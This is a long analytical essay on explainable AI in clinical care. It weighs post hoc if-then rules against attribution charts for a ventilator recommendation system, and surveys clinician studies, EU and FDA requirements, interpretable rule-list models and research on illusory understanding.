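Both the chart and the if-then sentence risk oversimplifying. The chart showed seven inputs and gave each a single bar, so it could not show that the effect of carbon dioxide depends on lung disease. But users could click a button to see the remaining inputs, which at least reminded them that the model uses more than seven. The if-then sentence gives no sign that it leaves anything out.

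The two formats differ much more in what people can learn from them. The ventilator rule names a condition and an action, as a hospital protocol does, so a nurse could follow it at any bedside. From "Carbon dioxide contributed 45 per cent", she could not work out which setting to choose or at what level to choose it. The physician who asked which consequences to draw from the chart had identified its main weakness as an explanation, but that weakness also makes the chart harder to misuse as a treatment rule.

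People can still learn something false from the chart. Someone who sees carbon dioxide at the top day after day may come to believe that it generally matters more than blood pressure for choosing ventilator settings. This belief is vaguer than a rule and harder to apply directly, but it could influence which measurement a resident looks at first.

A caveat would be about equally burdensome for either format, so the third reason doesn't justify treating them differently. The rule's resemblance to an instruction therefore justifies removing the rule and keeping the chart only because of what people might learn. Someone who objects mainly that the rule makes the model look too simple should have serious doubts about the chart too.

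Rewording the rule would help to separate the objection to its wording from the objection to its simplification. Designers could write, "The system recommended 22 breaths a minute for 96 of 100 simulated patients with carbon dioxide above 55 and pH below 7.30." This has the same content as the if-then rule but reads as a description of software. If clinicians accepted this version and did not apply it to other patients, the wording was the problem. If they still found it misleading about the model, the simplification was the problem, and the chart would need the same test.

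The wording of the chart's labels matters too. Grote gives an invented attribution for a patient at risk of kidney failure: 25 per cent advanced age, 20 per cent high blood pressure and 15 per cent high creatinine. "High blood pressure" already implies a rough threshold. If a designer replaced it with "blood pressure above 140", the chart would contain part of a rule.

The physicians may have had simpler reasons for their choice. They knew the model well, so a one-line rule may have seemed especially crude to them. They may also have disliked the particular rule on the screen; one of them wrote that relationships "cannot be established in this way". A new group of physicians, shown a different rule, might see less difference between the two formats.

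### Ersatz understanding

The physicians' worry about a false sense of understanding had already appeared in the debate on medical AI. In *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care* (2021), Babic, Gerke and colleagues objected to the growing demand for explainable medical AI. They wrote that post hoc explanations produce "ersatz understanding", the false impression of understanding a black box better than before.

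A post hoc explanation only approximates the black box, so the reasons it gives are not necessarily the reasons for the prediction. Babic and colleagues therefore argue that a user who reads them will feel better informed but is unlikely to have learned how the black box works.

They apply this to attributions, heat maps and counterfactuals as well as to simple surrogate models. Unlike the German physicians, they would not exempt the bar chart, but they do exempt inherently interpretable models, such as classification trees.

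Babic and colleagues add several practical objections. Two almost identical patients can get different explanations, as Qureshi and colleagues later found for Anchors rules. Users may combine an explanation with what they already believe into a convincing but false story, and a simple rationale can make them overconfident. Explanations can also mislead accident investigators. Suppose the ventilator system recommends a harmful setting because someone entered the wrong blood pressure. If the rule on the screen mentions only carbon dioxide and pH, investigators may check the blood gas machine first.

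A rule that covers only some patients can be exactly right about them. If a network recommends 22 breaths for every patient with carbon dioxide above 55 and pH below 7.30, the rule is true of those patients' recommendations, though it does not show how the network arrived at them or what it recommends for anyone else. Babic and colleagues therefore make too strong a claim when they say that an approximation cannot be perfect because it would then be no different from the black box. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who favours interpretable models, has similarly argued that post hoc explanations must be wrong. The physician who wrote that the rule represents the model "only incompletely" made a claim that is easier to defend.

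*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026), published in the Hastings Center Report, replies to critics such as Babic and colleagues. It accepts that post hoc explanations do not reproduce a model's reasoning, but argues that they can still provide functional understanding, which is the ability to predict how the output will change when the input changes. A doctor can have this understanding without knowing anything about the network's weights.

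Defenders of these explanations compare them with scientific models, which help people understand the world although they are literally false. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, describes a similar defence based on the ideal gas law, which ignores the forces between gas molecules but still predicts how pressure changes with temperature. Physicists know when to stop using the gas law because they know it becomes inaccurate at very high pressures and low temperatures, but a nurse who reads the ventilator rule on the tablet has no information about when that rule becomes inaccurate. Holm acknowledges that explanation methods still have to meet the standards of validated scientific models.

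Hatherley and colleagues also argue that critics hold machines to a higher standard than people. Experts often give reasons that do not match how they reached a judgement, and other doctors rely on those reasons anyway. The comparison is fair as far as accuracy goes, but the German mock-up offered only one fixed sentence. A resident can ask a consultant whether the same setting would suit a patient with asthma, and the consultant can qualify or withdraw the reason.

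In a footnote, Hatherley and colleagues give an example that supports the critics. A manager rejects a proposal, citing a lack of money, but his actual reason is worry about his own position. The lack of money may be a good reason to reject the proposal, but finding the money would not change his decision. A rule can mislead a nurse in the same way. If it attributes the recommendation to high carbon dioxide, she will expect a new recommendation once the level falls. But if the network was responding mainly to something else, the recommendation will stay the same.

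Functional understanding is therefore a useful test of the rules, because researchers can measure it by showing clinicians a rule, changing a patient's values and asking what the system will then recommend. If clinicians predict the recommendations well, their understanding is not ersatz in any sense that matters for patient care. If they predict badly but feel confident, the physicians and Babic and colleagues are right. The German study did not test this, because its questions covered only what information the rule gave.

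*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, also warns that a persuasive explanation may raise trust without helping clinicians distinguish correct outputs from incorrect ones. Helping them do so is a stricter test than helping them predict the model, since a doctor could know what the system will recommend and still not notice when it is wrong.

### Validation before explanation

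Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in The Lancet Digital Health in 2021 that rigorous testing, rather than explanations, should give doctors a reason to rely on a black box. In their view, developers should validate a system in many different populations, show that it improves patients' health and check that it does not disadvantage marginalised groups. Holm calls this the Validation View, under which a clinician is justified in using a system's output without an explanation if the system has passed the tests that medicine requires of drugs and devices.

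The main argument for leaving rules out is an analogy with drugs. Doctors have prescribed some drugs for decades without knowing how they work, because randomised trials showed that patients benefited. Babic and colleagues make the same comparison and add that many physicians do not know the details of those trials either. These physicians trust a drug because a regulator and other experts have examined it.

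Ghassemi and her co-authors also use heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced a model, to illustrate an "interpretability gap". A heat map may highlight part of a lung without showing what the model detected there. The doctor usually assumes it was whatever she would have looked for herself.

This objection is much weaker for rules. In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) point out that a measurement in a patient's record has a meaning of its own, unlike a pixel. They argue that a clinician may be able to judge whether an output is sensible if the explanation singles out the patient's body mass index and glucose. Everyone in intensive care knows what "carbon dioxide above 55" means, though they may still have to guess why the model responds to it. The clear wording therefore helps with the interpretability gap, but it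 also makes the rule easier to remember and apply to another patient, which adds to the physicians' second worry.

Putting validation first does not by itself settle whether the screen should show the rule. Babic and colleagues want regulators to ask how a system performs when its intended users work with it. Those users see the rule, so a trial could assign some intensive-care units a screen with the rule and others the same screen without it. If patients did better with the rule, the validation-first position would favour showing it, even if the rule described the model poorly.

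For now, this position has little support in the case of IntelliLung, which is still in an observational study. Without the rule, clinicians would have neither a validated recommendation nor an explanation. A hospital that follows the physicians' advice because it puts validation first should wait for that validation before using the system to treat patients.

Critics also doubt the comparison with drugs. Grote argues that a model's performance does not transfer between hospitals as a drug's effects do. Hospitals may treat different patients, label data differently or use different cameras. He cites a study of models that detected Covid-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many relied on text markers, the edges of the image or the position of the patient's shoulders. Such a model could pass a test at one hospital and fail at another, and an explanation might reveal why.

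Cinà and colleagues, three of whom also interviewed the Dutch clinicians about explanations, argue that models can be both validated and explained. Trials are slow and expensive, and developers could use explanations to discard implausible models before starting one. They also recommend training users rather than abandoning a tool because people misuse it. Many researchers misunderstand p-values, they note, but that is no reason to give up significance testing.

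Most of these uses do not require showing a rule on a nurse's tablet. A developer can examine a thousand rules in an office, compare them with the model and discard the misleading ones. *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's report on a talk by Ghassemi, describes her as supporting the use of explanations to audit and monitor systems for flaws and bias, while warning that advice that seems transparent can cause overconfidence. Babic and colleagues also accept that researchers may use approximations to generate hypotheses that they can test. The physicians' request to leave rules out of the interface is compatible with all of this.

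Cinà and colleagues make one argument that does apply at the bedside. Users can notice strange reasons and report them, which may reveal a fault that affects many patients. Removing the rule would remove this check. But when the rule is an approximation, the nurse cannot know whether a strange threshold comes from the model or from the extraction method. Her report could uncover a dangerous model or send engineers looking for a fault that does not exist. Whether the check is worth having depends on how often each happens, which a hospital could count during a pilot.

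Patients may also need reasons for a recommendation, which a validation study cannot provide. In an example Holm discusses, an AI system recommends that a woman with breast cancer have both breasts removed. Her doctor can tell her that the system is accurate and describe the side effects, but not why it ranks this operation above the alternatives. Holm argues that validation is not enough here, because doctor and patient are supposed to decide together and need to discuss the reasons.

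A post hoc rule would answer her question poorly. It could describe when the system tends to recommend the operation, but it would not show that the operation works better for women like her. If the rule misdescribed the model, the doctor would also be giving her a reason that played no part in the recommendation. She would learn more from trial results for the different operations.

Babic and colleagues accept that some decisions require reasons in advance. They imagine a system that predicts kidney damage to decide who gets one of a limited number of dialysis machines. Because fairness matters here, they would use an interpretable model from the outset, even if it were less accurate. A patient who did not get a machine could then see the rule the system had actually used.

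## The case for showing rules, as explanations or as the model itself

When clinicians compare several kinds of explanation, most report that rules help a little. People who want to show post hoc rules rely mainly on these reports and on the argument that doctors and patients are owed reasons. Others propose replacing the black box with rules, so that the explanation no longer approximates the model. This would answer some, but not all, of the German physicians' objections.

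### Thirty-nine clinicians and a rule with four conditions

A July 2026 preprint by Brown and colleagues describes one of the largest studies in which clinicians judged explanations. The researchers recruited intensive care and hospital medicine staff at two American health systems. Sixty-two people started the survey and 39 finished it: 21 nurses, 17 physicians and one person who did not give a role.

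The model was a neural network trained on 284,302 hospital admissions. It uses 55 variables recorded over time to estimate the risk that a patient on an ordinary ward will die or need intensive care within 24 hours. The researchers ran real explanation methods on this model, using Anchors to produce the rules, whereas the German ventilator screens were mock-ups. They made five synthetic patients by taking real patients from the top 5 per cent of predicted risk and changing some values to raise the risk further. An expert clinician checked that the results were realistic.

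For one patient, Anchors produced a rule with four conditions:

- Lactate was above 1.4 at 20.4 hours after admission.
- The oxygen concentration the patient was breathing was above 21 per cent at 25.8 hours.
- The breathing rate was above 20 at 25.8 hours.
- The heart rate was above 92 at 25.8 hours.

If all four hold, the model places the patient in the top 5 per cent of risk. Ordinary air is 21 per cent oxygen, so the second condition means the patient was receiving extra oxygen. A breathing rate just above 20 is slightly fast. A heart rate of 93 is normal, and so is a lactate of 1.5 mmol/L in most laboratories. Few clinicians would worry about any one of these values, but the rule shows that together they are enough for the model to rate the patient as high-risk, almost regardless of the other measurements.

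Unlike a bar chart, the rule shows which corrections to the data would probably leave the prediction unchanged. Suppose a nurse suspects that a mistyped potassium value caused the alarm. The rule does not mention potassium, so she can infer that correcting the value would probably not change the prediction. But if someone had miscounted the breathing rate, the rule would no longer apply, and she would not know what the model would predict.

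After each explanation, participants rated three statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). The table shows the average ratings.

| Statement | Attribution | Counterfactual | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| It increased my trust in the model's predictions | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| It increased my understanding of the model | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| I understood the explanation | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |

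A score of 1 means "agree somewhat", so the average rating of rules was between neutral and mild agreement. After adjustment for the case, the order of the explanations and the participants' backgrounds, attributions scored about 0.2 higher than rules on every statement, and the differences were statistically significant. When participants rated each type again at the end of the survey, the differences on these three statements were no longer significant. Rules then scored 0.82 for being understood, and attributions scored 0.85.

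The written comments were harsher. Of 25 comments on rules, 12 were negative and five positive, while 15 of 24 comments on attributions were positive. However, the attribution display had the advantage of plotting each measurement over time, whereas the rule was plain text. The display also included every variable mentioned in the other two explanations, in addition to its own top five.

The ratings of understanding in the table are all self-reported. Participants did not have to predict what the model would do if the patient's lactate fell, so a clinician with a false sense of understanding could have given the same ratings as one who understood the model. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that self-reports do not always match objective measures. Some participants did change their ranking of the patient's risk factors after reading the rules, so the rules had some effect on their thinking.

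The trust ratings are also hard to interpret, because the model labelled all five patients high-risk and the expert agreed that they looked high-risk. More trust was therefore appropriate in every case. A hospital would need to know whether the rules also raise trust when the model is wrong.

Thirty-two of the 38 participants who answered the question preferred a short list of the most important conditions to the full rule, although the rules had only 3.8 conditions on average. But a shortened rule would describe the model less accurately. Anchors adds conditions until the rule is precise enough, so a designer who deletes "breathing rate above 20" can no longer claim that the other three conditions are sufficient, because some patients who meet them may be outside the model's top 5 per cent.

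Some participants still wanted rules. Eighteen of the 39 wanted to see several types of explanation together, and 13 of those included rules in their preferred combination. Physicians' average rating of the importance of explanations in general also rose from 1.50 to 1.89 after they used them, while the nurses' average stayed at 1.0. Brown and colleagues suggest that nurses follow fixed protocols more often and have less use for a model's reasons. The German nurses' preference for the first screen, which had no explanations, fits this.

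### Some clinicians do prefer rules

*Prescribing a dose of transparency* (Haas, Högemann and Thomas, 2026) reports interviews with 15 German professionals who care for patients with heart disease, including 12 cardiologists. Each participant saw a prototype that predicts from seven blood values whether a patient's heart failure is about to worsen, with three explanations for the same patient: an attribution chart, a table of counterfactuals and an Anchors rule with two conditions. Ten participants ranked the rule last and two ranked it first.

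Ten of the 15 participants complained that the rule was too simple or told them nothing new, but 11 also found something useful about it. An internist said, "I don't need the AI to restate it." One cardiologist could imagine the rule in a discharge letter to a general practitioner. Another liked that it took only three lines and gave "cut-offs I can keep at hand", which is very close to what the German ventilation physicians feared. Haas and colleagues warn that a rule with two conditions may give "a false sense of understanding", but they would still offer rules as an option where simple thresholds help.

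Clinicians' specialty may affect which explanations they prefer. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) tested explanations on five emergency physicians and five infectious-disease specialists at a hospital in Pavia, Italy, who had to decide whether Covid-19 patients needed a hospital bed or could go home. For each patient, the clinicians saw a SHAP chart and a small decision tree, which can be read as if-then rules, both explaining a black-box model. They also saw a Bayesian network, a separate model that links variables by probabilities and is meant to be interpretable in itself.

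The infectious-disease specialists chose the SHAP chart as the most suitable explanation in 72 per cent of their cases. The emergency physicians chose the chart in 44 per cent of theirs and the tree in 36 per cent. One emergency physician, who talked through his reasoning as he worked, said the tree resembled the flowcharts he used in his head. He and a colleague from infectious diseases each spent an average of more than 30 seconds on the tree and 17 seconds on the chart.

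The tree agreed with the black box on 48 of the 50 patients, a fidelity of 96 per cent. But the researchers chose cases so that half the predictions were wrong, and the ten clinicians, who judged ten cases each, still agreed with 86 of the 100 predictions. They must therefore have accepted at least 36 of the 50 wrong ones. Bergomi and colleagues say they cannot attribute this agreement to any one explanation, because participants gave their opinion only after seeing all three. The study also had no group without explanations, and the think-aloud sessions suggested that the wrong predictions concerned harder cases.

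In an earlier study, *Human-centered XAI*, Schoonderwoerd, Jorritsma and colleagues (2021) started the design process by asking clinicians what they wanted. They gave six Dutch paediatricians an invented case of a seven-year-old girl with signs of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and a list of 20 things a decision support system could tell them. All six rated seven items as important or very important, whether or not the system agreed with their diagnosis. These included how certain the system was, the evidence for and against the diagnosis, and how well the system had performed on similar patients.

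The seven items did not include the two that a rule conveys best: why the system chose this diagnosis over another, and the value at which the diagnosis would have changed. None of the paediatricians rated such a threshold above "somewhat important" for their own explanations of a diagnosis to a colleague who already agreed.

Schoonderwoerd and colleagues then drew 12 mock-up screens. One let the doctor pick an alternative diagnosis and showed a rule explaining why the system preferred ADHD. Each threshold had the child's actual score beside it, so the doctor could see whether the child had passed it narrowly or by a wide margin. Every mock-up, including this one, had a median rating of at least 4 out of 5 for being understandable. But the researchers wrote the rule by hand, without a model behind it, so it could not misdescribe one.

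The results of these studies are difficult to compare because they addressed different questions about different rules. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) describes the field as highly fragmented, with methods that range from simulations to clinical trials. Attribution charts can also be popular without being easy to read. *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems*, a scoping review, reports that many healthcare professionals found explanations, particularly SHAP charts, difficult to interpret. Popularity among clinicians is therefore weak evidence for showing rules, and equally weak evidence for rejecting them in favor of charts.

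### Reasons for patients and colleagues

Clinicians also want explanations because they have to defend their decisions. Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019), in *What Clinicians Want*, interviewed ten intensive-care and emergency clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto before the hospital had introduced learned models. The clinicians saw explanations mainly as a way to justify their decisions to patients and colleagues. One senior emergency clinician said of unexplained differences between a model and the current protocol, "we are going to be nervous."

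A rule seems well suited to explaining why a program has flagged a patient. Suppose a ward nurse asks for an urgent review because a program has put her patient in the top 5 per cent of risk. The doctor on call will want to know why, and "fast breathing, extra oxygen and a raised heart rate" is easier to say over the telephone than seven percentages. The doctor can also check these signs at the bedside.

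But the nurse could report those measurements without the rule. The rule adds the claim that those measurements made the model raise the alarm, which the doctor needs only if she wants to judge the model as well as the patient. If the rule misdescribes the model, the measurements may still be a good reason for the doctor to come, but she and the nurse will both have learned something false about the model.

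Tonekaboni and colleagues also report that clinicians wanted models whose reasoning resembles evidence-based medicine, and give a decision tree as an example of a transparent design. Clinicians could accept imperfect accuracy if they knew where and why a model performed poorly. A model made of rules meets these requests better than a rule extracted from a black box, because an extracted rule doesn't show when it fails.

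### What European and American law require

Supporters of explanations often argue that the law will soon require them. Bergomi and colleagues overstate what the European Union's AI Act requires when they write that any AI system in clinical practice will have to explain its reasoning to users.

Most medical software that needs an outside body's approval as a medical device counts as high-risk under the Act. Article 13 requires such a system to be transparent enough for its deployers, here hospitals, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The manufacturer must supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks. The instructions must also describe, "where applicable", the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output. Article 13 does not mention if-then rules, feature importance or any other format for explanations.

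Article 14 of the Act, on human oversight, requires that the people who supervise the system be able to understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly and override it. For interpreting the output, it mentions the available interpretation tools and methods as an example of what to consider, and a manufacturer could provide a post hoc rule as such a tool. But Article 14 also requires that supervisors be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. A rule that gave nurses false security would work against this requirement, so the German physicians could cite the same article in support of leaving the rule out.

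These duties do not yet apply. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026), it postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

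Article 86 gives individuals a narrow right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful. The person can then ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. Annex III includes emergency triage of patients and decisions about eligibility for public healthcare, but not programs that recommend ventilator settings. A hospital could answer a triage patient's request in plain language, without extracting anything from the model.

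The part of the Act that contains Article 86 began to apply on 2 August 2026. But the article depends on the high-risk category, and Parliament and the member states postponed the rules for that category, so it is unclear how much a patient could use the article before December 2027.

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision support software from the definition of a medical device, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not regulate it as one. One condition is that a health professional can "independently review the basis" of a recommendation and so does not have to rely primarily on the software. Software that does not meet this condition is still legal, but the FDA can regulate it as a device.

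The FDA's guidance on clinical decision support software, revised in January 2026, recommends that manufacturers meet the condition by describing in plain language the logic or methods behind the recommendations, the data used to develop them and the results of validation. It also recommends telling the user when relevant patient information is missing. The guidance is not binding and does not prescribe rules or any other kind of post hoc explanation. It treats urgency as a reason to doubt that a professional can review a recommendation independently, so a system for intensive care may have difficulty qualifying, whatever it displays.

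A post hoc rule is also a poor fit for the American condition that the professional review the basis of the recommendation, because that basis is the network's computation, which the rule only approximates. If the model itself were made of rules, the clinician could review the actual basis. But neither law requires manufacturers to build such a model, and both allow a black box with good documentation.

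### Making the rules the model

Cynthia Rudin made the best-known argument for replacing black boxes in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019). A post hoc explanation can disagree with the black box, and the user cannot tell for which patients it does. An inherently interpretable model does not have this problem as long as the screen shows the rules the program runs, because those rules are both the explanation and the computation.

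Defenders of post hoc explanations could accept this much. Rudin's more controversial claim is that developers usually lose little or no accuracy by choosing an interpretable model when the data consist of meaningful variables, such as age and blood pressure. If she is right, a hospital has no good reason to accept an approximate rule, since it could have an exact one with little or no loss of accuracy.

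*Interpretable Classifiers Using Rules and Bayesian Analysis* (Letham, Rudin and colleagues, 2015) presents a list of rules for predicting strokes, learned from the records of 12,586 American patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause blood clots. The algorithm considered thousands of diagnoses and drugs, along with age and sex, and produced seven lines. The user starts at the top and stops at the first line that fits the patient.

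| Line | Condition | Risk of stroke within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Paralysis of one side of the body, and over 60 | 58.9% |
| 2 | Otherwise, a disorder of the brain's blood vessels | 47.8% |
| 3 | Otherwise, a previous transient ischaemic attack (a brief "mini-stroke") | 23.8% |
| 4 | Otherwise, a blocked or narrowed carotid artery without a stroke | 15.8% |
| 5 | Otherwise, an altered state of consciousness, and over 60 | 16.0% |
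| 6 | Otherwise, aged 70 or under | 4.6% |
| 7 | Everyone else | 8.7% |

For a 66-year-old woman who has had a mini-stroke but none of the other conditions, the first two lines do not apply and the third does, so her estimated risk is 23.8 per cent. By checking those three lines, her doctor has carried out the model's whole computation and can be sure that nothing else in her record affected the result.

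Such a list would answer the German physicians' first objection, that the rule makes the system look simpler than it is, because the list is the whole system. It could also answer their second objection, that users might learn rules nobody has validated. Unlike a trial of a black box, a test of the stroke list on new patients would test the rules themselves. If the list performed well at other hospitals, it would become a validated clinical rule, and there would be less reason to worry about a resident remembering it.

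### How much accuracy do interpretable models lose?

Letham and colleagues compared their list with other methods by repeatedly holding back part of the data for testing. On a scale from 0.5 (guessing) to 1, the list scored 0.756, a random forest scored 0.774, and CHADS2, a points score that doctors already used for these patients, scored 0.721.

These scores mean that in 1,000 pairs of patients, each with one who went on to have a stroke and one who did not, the random forest gives the higher risk to the patient who had the stroke in about 774 pairs, the rule list in 756 and CHADS2 in 721. The rule list is right in 18 fewer pairs than the forest, but in 35 more than CHADS2. Whether a model that fits on a card is worth the loss of 18 pairs depends on what doctors do with the prediction. All the patients came from one database, so this was internal validation only.

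How much accuracy is lost by using rules depends partly on the method, and older methods lost more. On Craven and Shavlik's heart-disease data from 1996, decision trees learned directly from the diagnoses were 13.5 percentage points less accurate than the neural network, a gap that would be hard to justify in a clinic. Newer algorithms search much more thoroughly for a short set of rules that is also accurate.

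More recent evidence mostly concerns generalized additive models, another kind of interpretable model. These learn a separate curve for each variable, for example one that shows how risk rises with age, and add up the values from all the curves. A reader can inspect every curve, but there are no if-then rules. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, compared seven such models with seven common machine-learning models on 20 tabular data sets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Haas and colleagues recommend inherently interpretable models over post hoc explanations where feasible, citing research on additive models, but their own study tested only post hoc explanations.

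These results support Rudin's general claim but not the narrower claim that a handful of rules will usually do as well as a black box. An additive model can represent a gradual rise in risk and use 30 variables at once, whereas a short rule list has to cut that rise into steps and can use only a few variables. A hospital that wants rules should ask how accurate the rules are, not how accurate interpretable models are in general.

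Rudin also argues that if a data set allows many different models with nearly the same accuracy, at least one of them is probably simple. The Rashomon effect, which makes extracted rules unstable, therefore also gives developers a reason to look for an interpretable model. The argument does not guarantee that one exists for any particular problem, and Rudin accepts that finding one can take considerable computation and expert effort.

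Choosing ventilator settings is harder than predicting strokes. The IntelliLung models choose six settings for each patient, and each choice affects the measurements used for the next. Benchmarks with one prediction per patient are therefore weak evidence of how well rules could work for ventilation. Lee and colleagues trained a decision tree to choose ventilator settings, which shows that developers can build a rule model for this task, but the tree divides carbon dioxide values oddly, which shows that readable rules are not necessarily good ones. A sensible test would run a rule model and a neural network on the same past records and have clinicians review the cases where the two models choose different settings.

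### A true account of a bad rule

An interpretable model needs no separate explanation that could misdescribe it, but the model can still be wrong about medicine. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a famous example from the 1990s, when researchers trained several models to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One method learned rules, and one of its rules was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

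The pattern was real because doctors, knowing that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, often sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died than average. The rule was accurate about both the model and the records. But a hospital that used it to decide whom to send home would have denied asthma patients the treatment that was keeping them alive.

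People usually cite this example in favour of interpretable models, with good reason. The researchers noticed the problem because they could read the rule. They decided against a more accurate neural network because it might have learned the same pattern, and others like it, without anyone noticing. Caruana and colleagues later trained an additive model with some interactions on pneumonia data. It scored 0.858, against 0.846 for a random forest, and experts could see and correct its asthma effect.

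The asthma case also shows that validation might not be enough. If other hospitals also send patients with asthma straight to intensive care, the rule will predict deaths correctly there too and pass an external test. That test would check predictions under current treatment, but the hospital wants to know what would happen if it changed the treatment. Someone with clinical knowledge has to spot the difference. The asthma rule was easy to spot because it contradicted what every doctor knew, but a false rule that agreed with common beliefs would probably go unnoticed.

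Readers can also misunderstand a rule that is both exact and medically reasonable. The sixth line of the stroke list gives a risk of 4.6 per cent for patients aged 70 or under. A doctor who remembers only that line might quote 4.6 per cent to a 66-year-old who has had a mini-stroke, although the model puts her risk at 23.8 per cent. It is easy to forget that the word "otherwise" excludes everyone who met an earlier condition. Readers could also wrongly conclude from the first line that paralysis causes strokes. Strokes often cause paralysis, so the line probably picks out many people who have already had one.

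A model can be interpretable in principle and still be hard for people to read. In the Pavia study, the Bayesian network was the only one of the three explanations that described its own model exactly, but clinicians rated it the least understandable and least helpful for decisions. The two clinicians who thought aloud often skipped the network, even though one was skilled enough in emergency medicine to compare the tree with his own flowcharts. Bergomi and colleagues suspect that their training video did not explain the network well enough. A short rule list would probably have done better, but its developers would still have to test whether nurses and doctors can use it correctly.

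## Do readers understand the model or only feel that they do?

Suppose a nurse has read this rule on the ventilator screen several times: if carbon dioxide is above 55 mmHg and blood pH is below 7.30, then set 22 breaths a minute. Researchers could measure her understanding of the model by asking her to rate how well she understands it, by showing her a new patient and asking which measurement decided the recommendation, or by hiding the recommendation and asking her to predict it.

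A reader might be able to name the measurement that decided the model's recommendation but fail to predict the recommendation itself. Naming the measurement is easier because she only has to remember what the rule was about. To predict the recommendation, she also needs to know the thresholds and what the model does when a patient doesn't meet the rule's conditions or has a disease that the rule leaves out.

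A false sense of understanding is a gap between a nurse's rating of her own understanding and her performance on the other two tests. If she predicts badly and knows it, she has no gap, and she has good reason to check the system's recommendations. Self-ratings alone cannot reveal the gap, so the self-reported understanding in Brown and colleagues' survey of clinicians does not show whether they understood the model or only felt that they did.

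### The illusion of explanatory depth

The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described this kind of overconfidence in 2002, in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood everyday devices, such as zips and flush toilets. They then explained in writing, as fully as they could, how some of these devices work, and rated their understanding again. They gave another rating after answering a question that tested their understanding, and a final one after reading an expert's explanation.

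*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) reports that people consistently lowered their ratings of their own understanding once they had to explain a device or apply what they knew. Rozenblit and Keil called this initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. The illusion is weaker for facts, procedures and film plots. Someone asked for the capital of a country finds out at once whether she knows it, but it is much harder to tell when an explanation of a lock is complete.

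People who can name the parts of a device tend to assume they know how the parts work together. A rule on a ventilator screen could encourage the same mistake, because it lists two of the model's inputs and connects them to a setting with the word "then".

Chromik and colleagues adapted the procedure to a learned model, which they explained with attributions rather than rules. The model was a random forest that used seven facts about a borrower to estimate the risk of a missed loan payment. Participants saw 16 loan requests in a spreadsheet, with red cells for facts that raised the predicted risk and blue cells for facts that lowered it. For one borrower, having three or more dependants lowered the prediction by 7 percentage points from the average of 32 per cent.

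Forty people from a university mailing list took part on a video call with a moderator, and 107 people with at least an undergraduate degree took part online without a moderator. Most said they had no practical knowledge of AI. They explored the spreadsheet for up to ten minutes, wrote 50 to 100 words on how the model worked, answered eight prediction questions and then saw how many they had got right. The table gives their average ratings of their own understanding, on a scale from 1 to 7.

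| When participants rated themselves | With a moderator | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | Not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the attributions | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing their own explanation | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After answering the prediction questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The online participants ended up less confident than they were before they saw any explanation. At the last step, 25 of the 40 people in the moderated group and 77 of the 107 online gave a lower rating than they had after exploring the attributions.

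Participants' predictions were only a little better than chance. Six questions asked for the predicted risk in one of five ranges, and two asked which of three borrowers had the highest or lowest risk. Someone who guessed would get about 1.9 of the eight right on average (6 × 1/5 + 2 × 1/3). The moderated group averaged 2.85 and the online group 2.66, so people had learned something about the model, but only enough to answer about one more question correctly.

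These scores alone do not show that people had overrated their understanding. Chromik and colleagues told participants that a rating of 4 meant understanding how important the inputs were relative to one another, and a person can know that without being able to predict a borrower's risk. The participants' revisions of their own ratings are better evidence, but most people would probably lower a rating after learning that they had got three of eight questions right, whether or not an explanation had misled them. Chromik and colleagues also had no group that answered the questions without attributions, so their study cannot show whether the attributions helped.

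In the original experiments, writing an explanation was enough to lower people's ratings of their own understanding. Here it was enough only in the moderated group, which spent an average of 10.9 minutes writing. The online group spent 6.7 minutes, and its rating hardly changed. Neither group became significantly less confident while answering the questions, although both got most of them wrong. The online group lowered its rating only after seeing the score.

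A nurse on a ward gets no such score. The German screen shows the recommendation before the reason, so she never has to make a prediction and find out that it was wrong.

### Rules and simulated insulin advice

Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021) tested rules more directly in *Evaluating XAI*, using all three measures. They asked 45 Dutch adults without diabetes to imagine that they had type 1 diabetes and needed insulin before a meal. A simulated system advised a higher or lower dose than usual. A third of the participants saw a rule with each piece of advice, a third saw examples and a third saw no explanation.

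Each rule named the deciding factor and the values at which the advice would change. In the paper's illustration, the system advises a lower dose because the temperature is below 10 degrees, and would have advised a normal dose if it were above 30. The example-based explanation described two similar past situations, one where the same advice was correct and one where different advice was correct.

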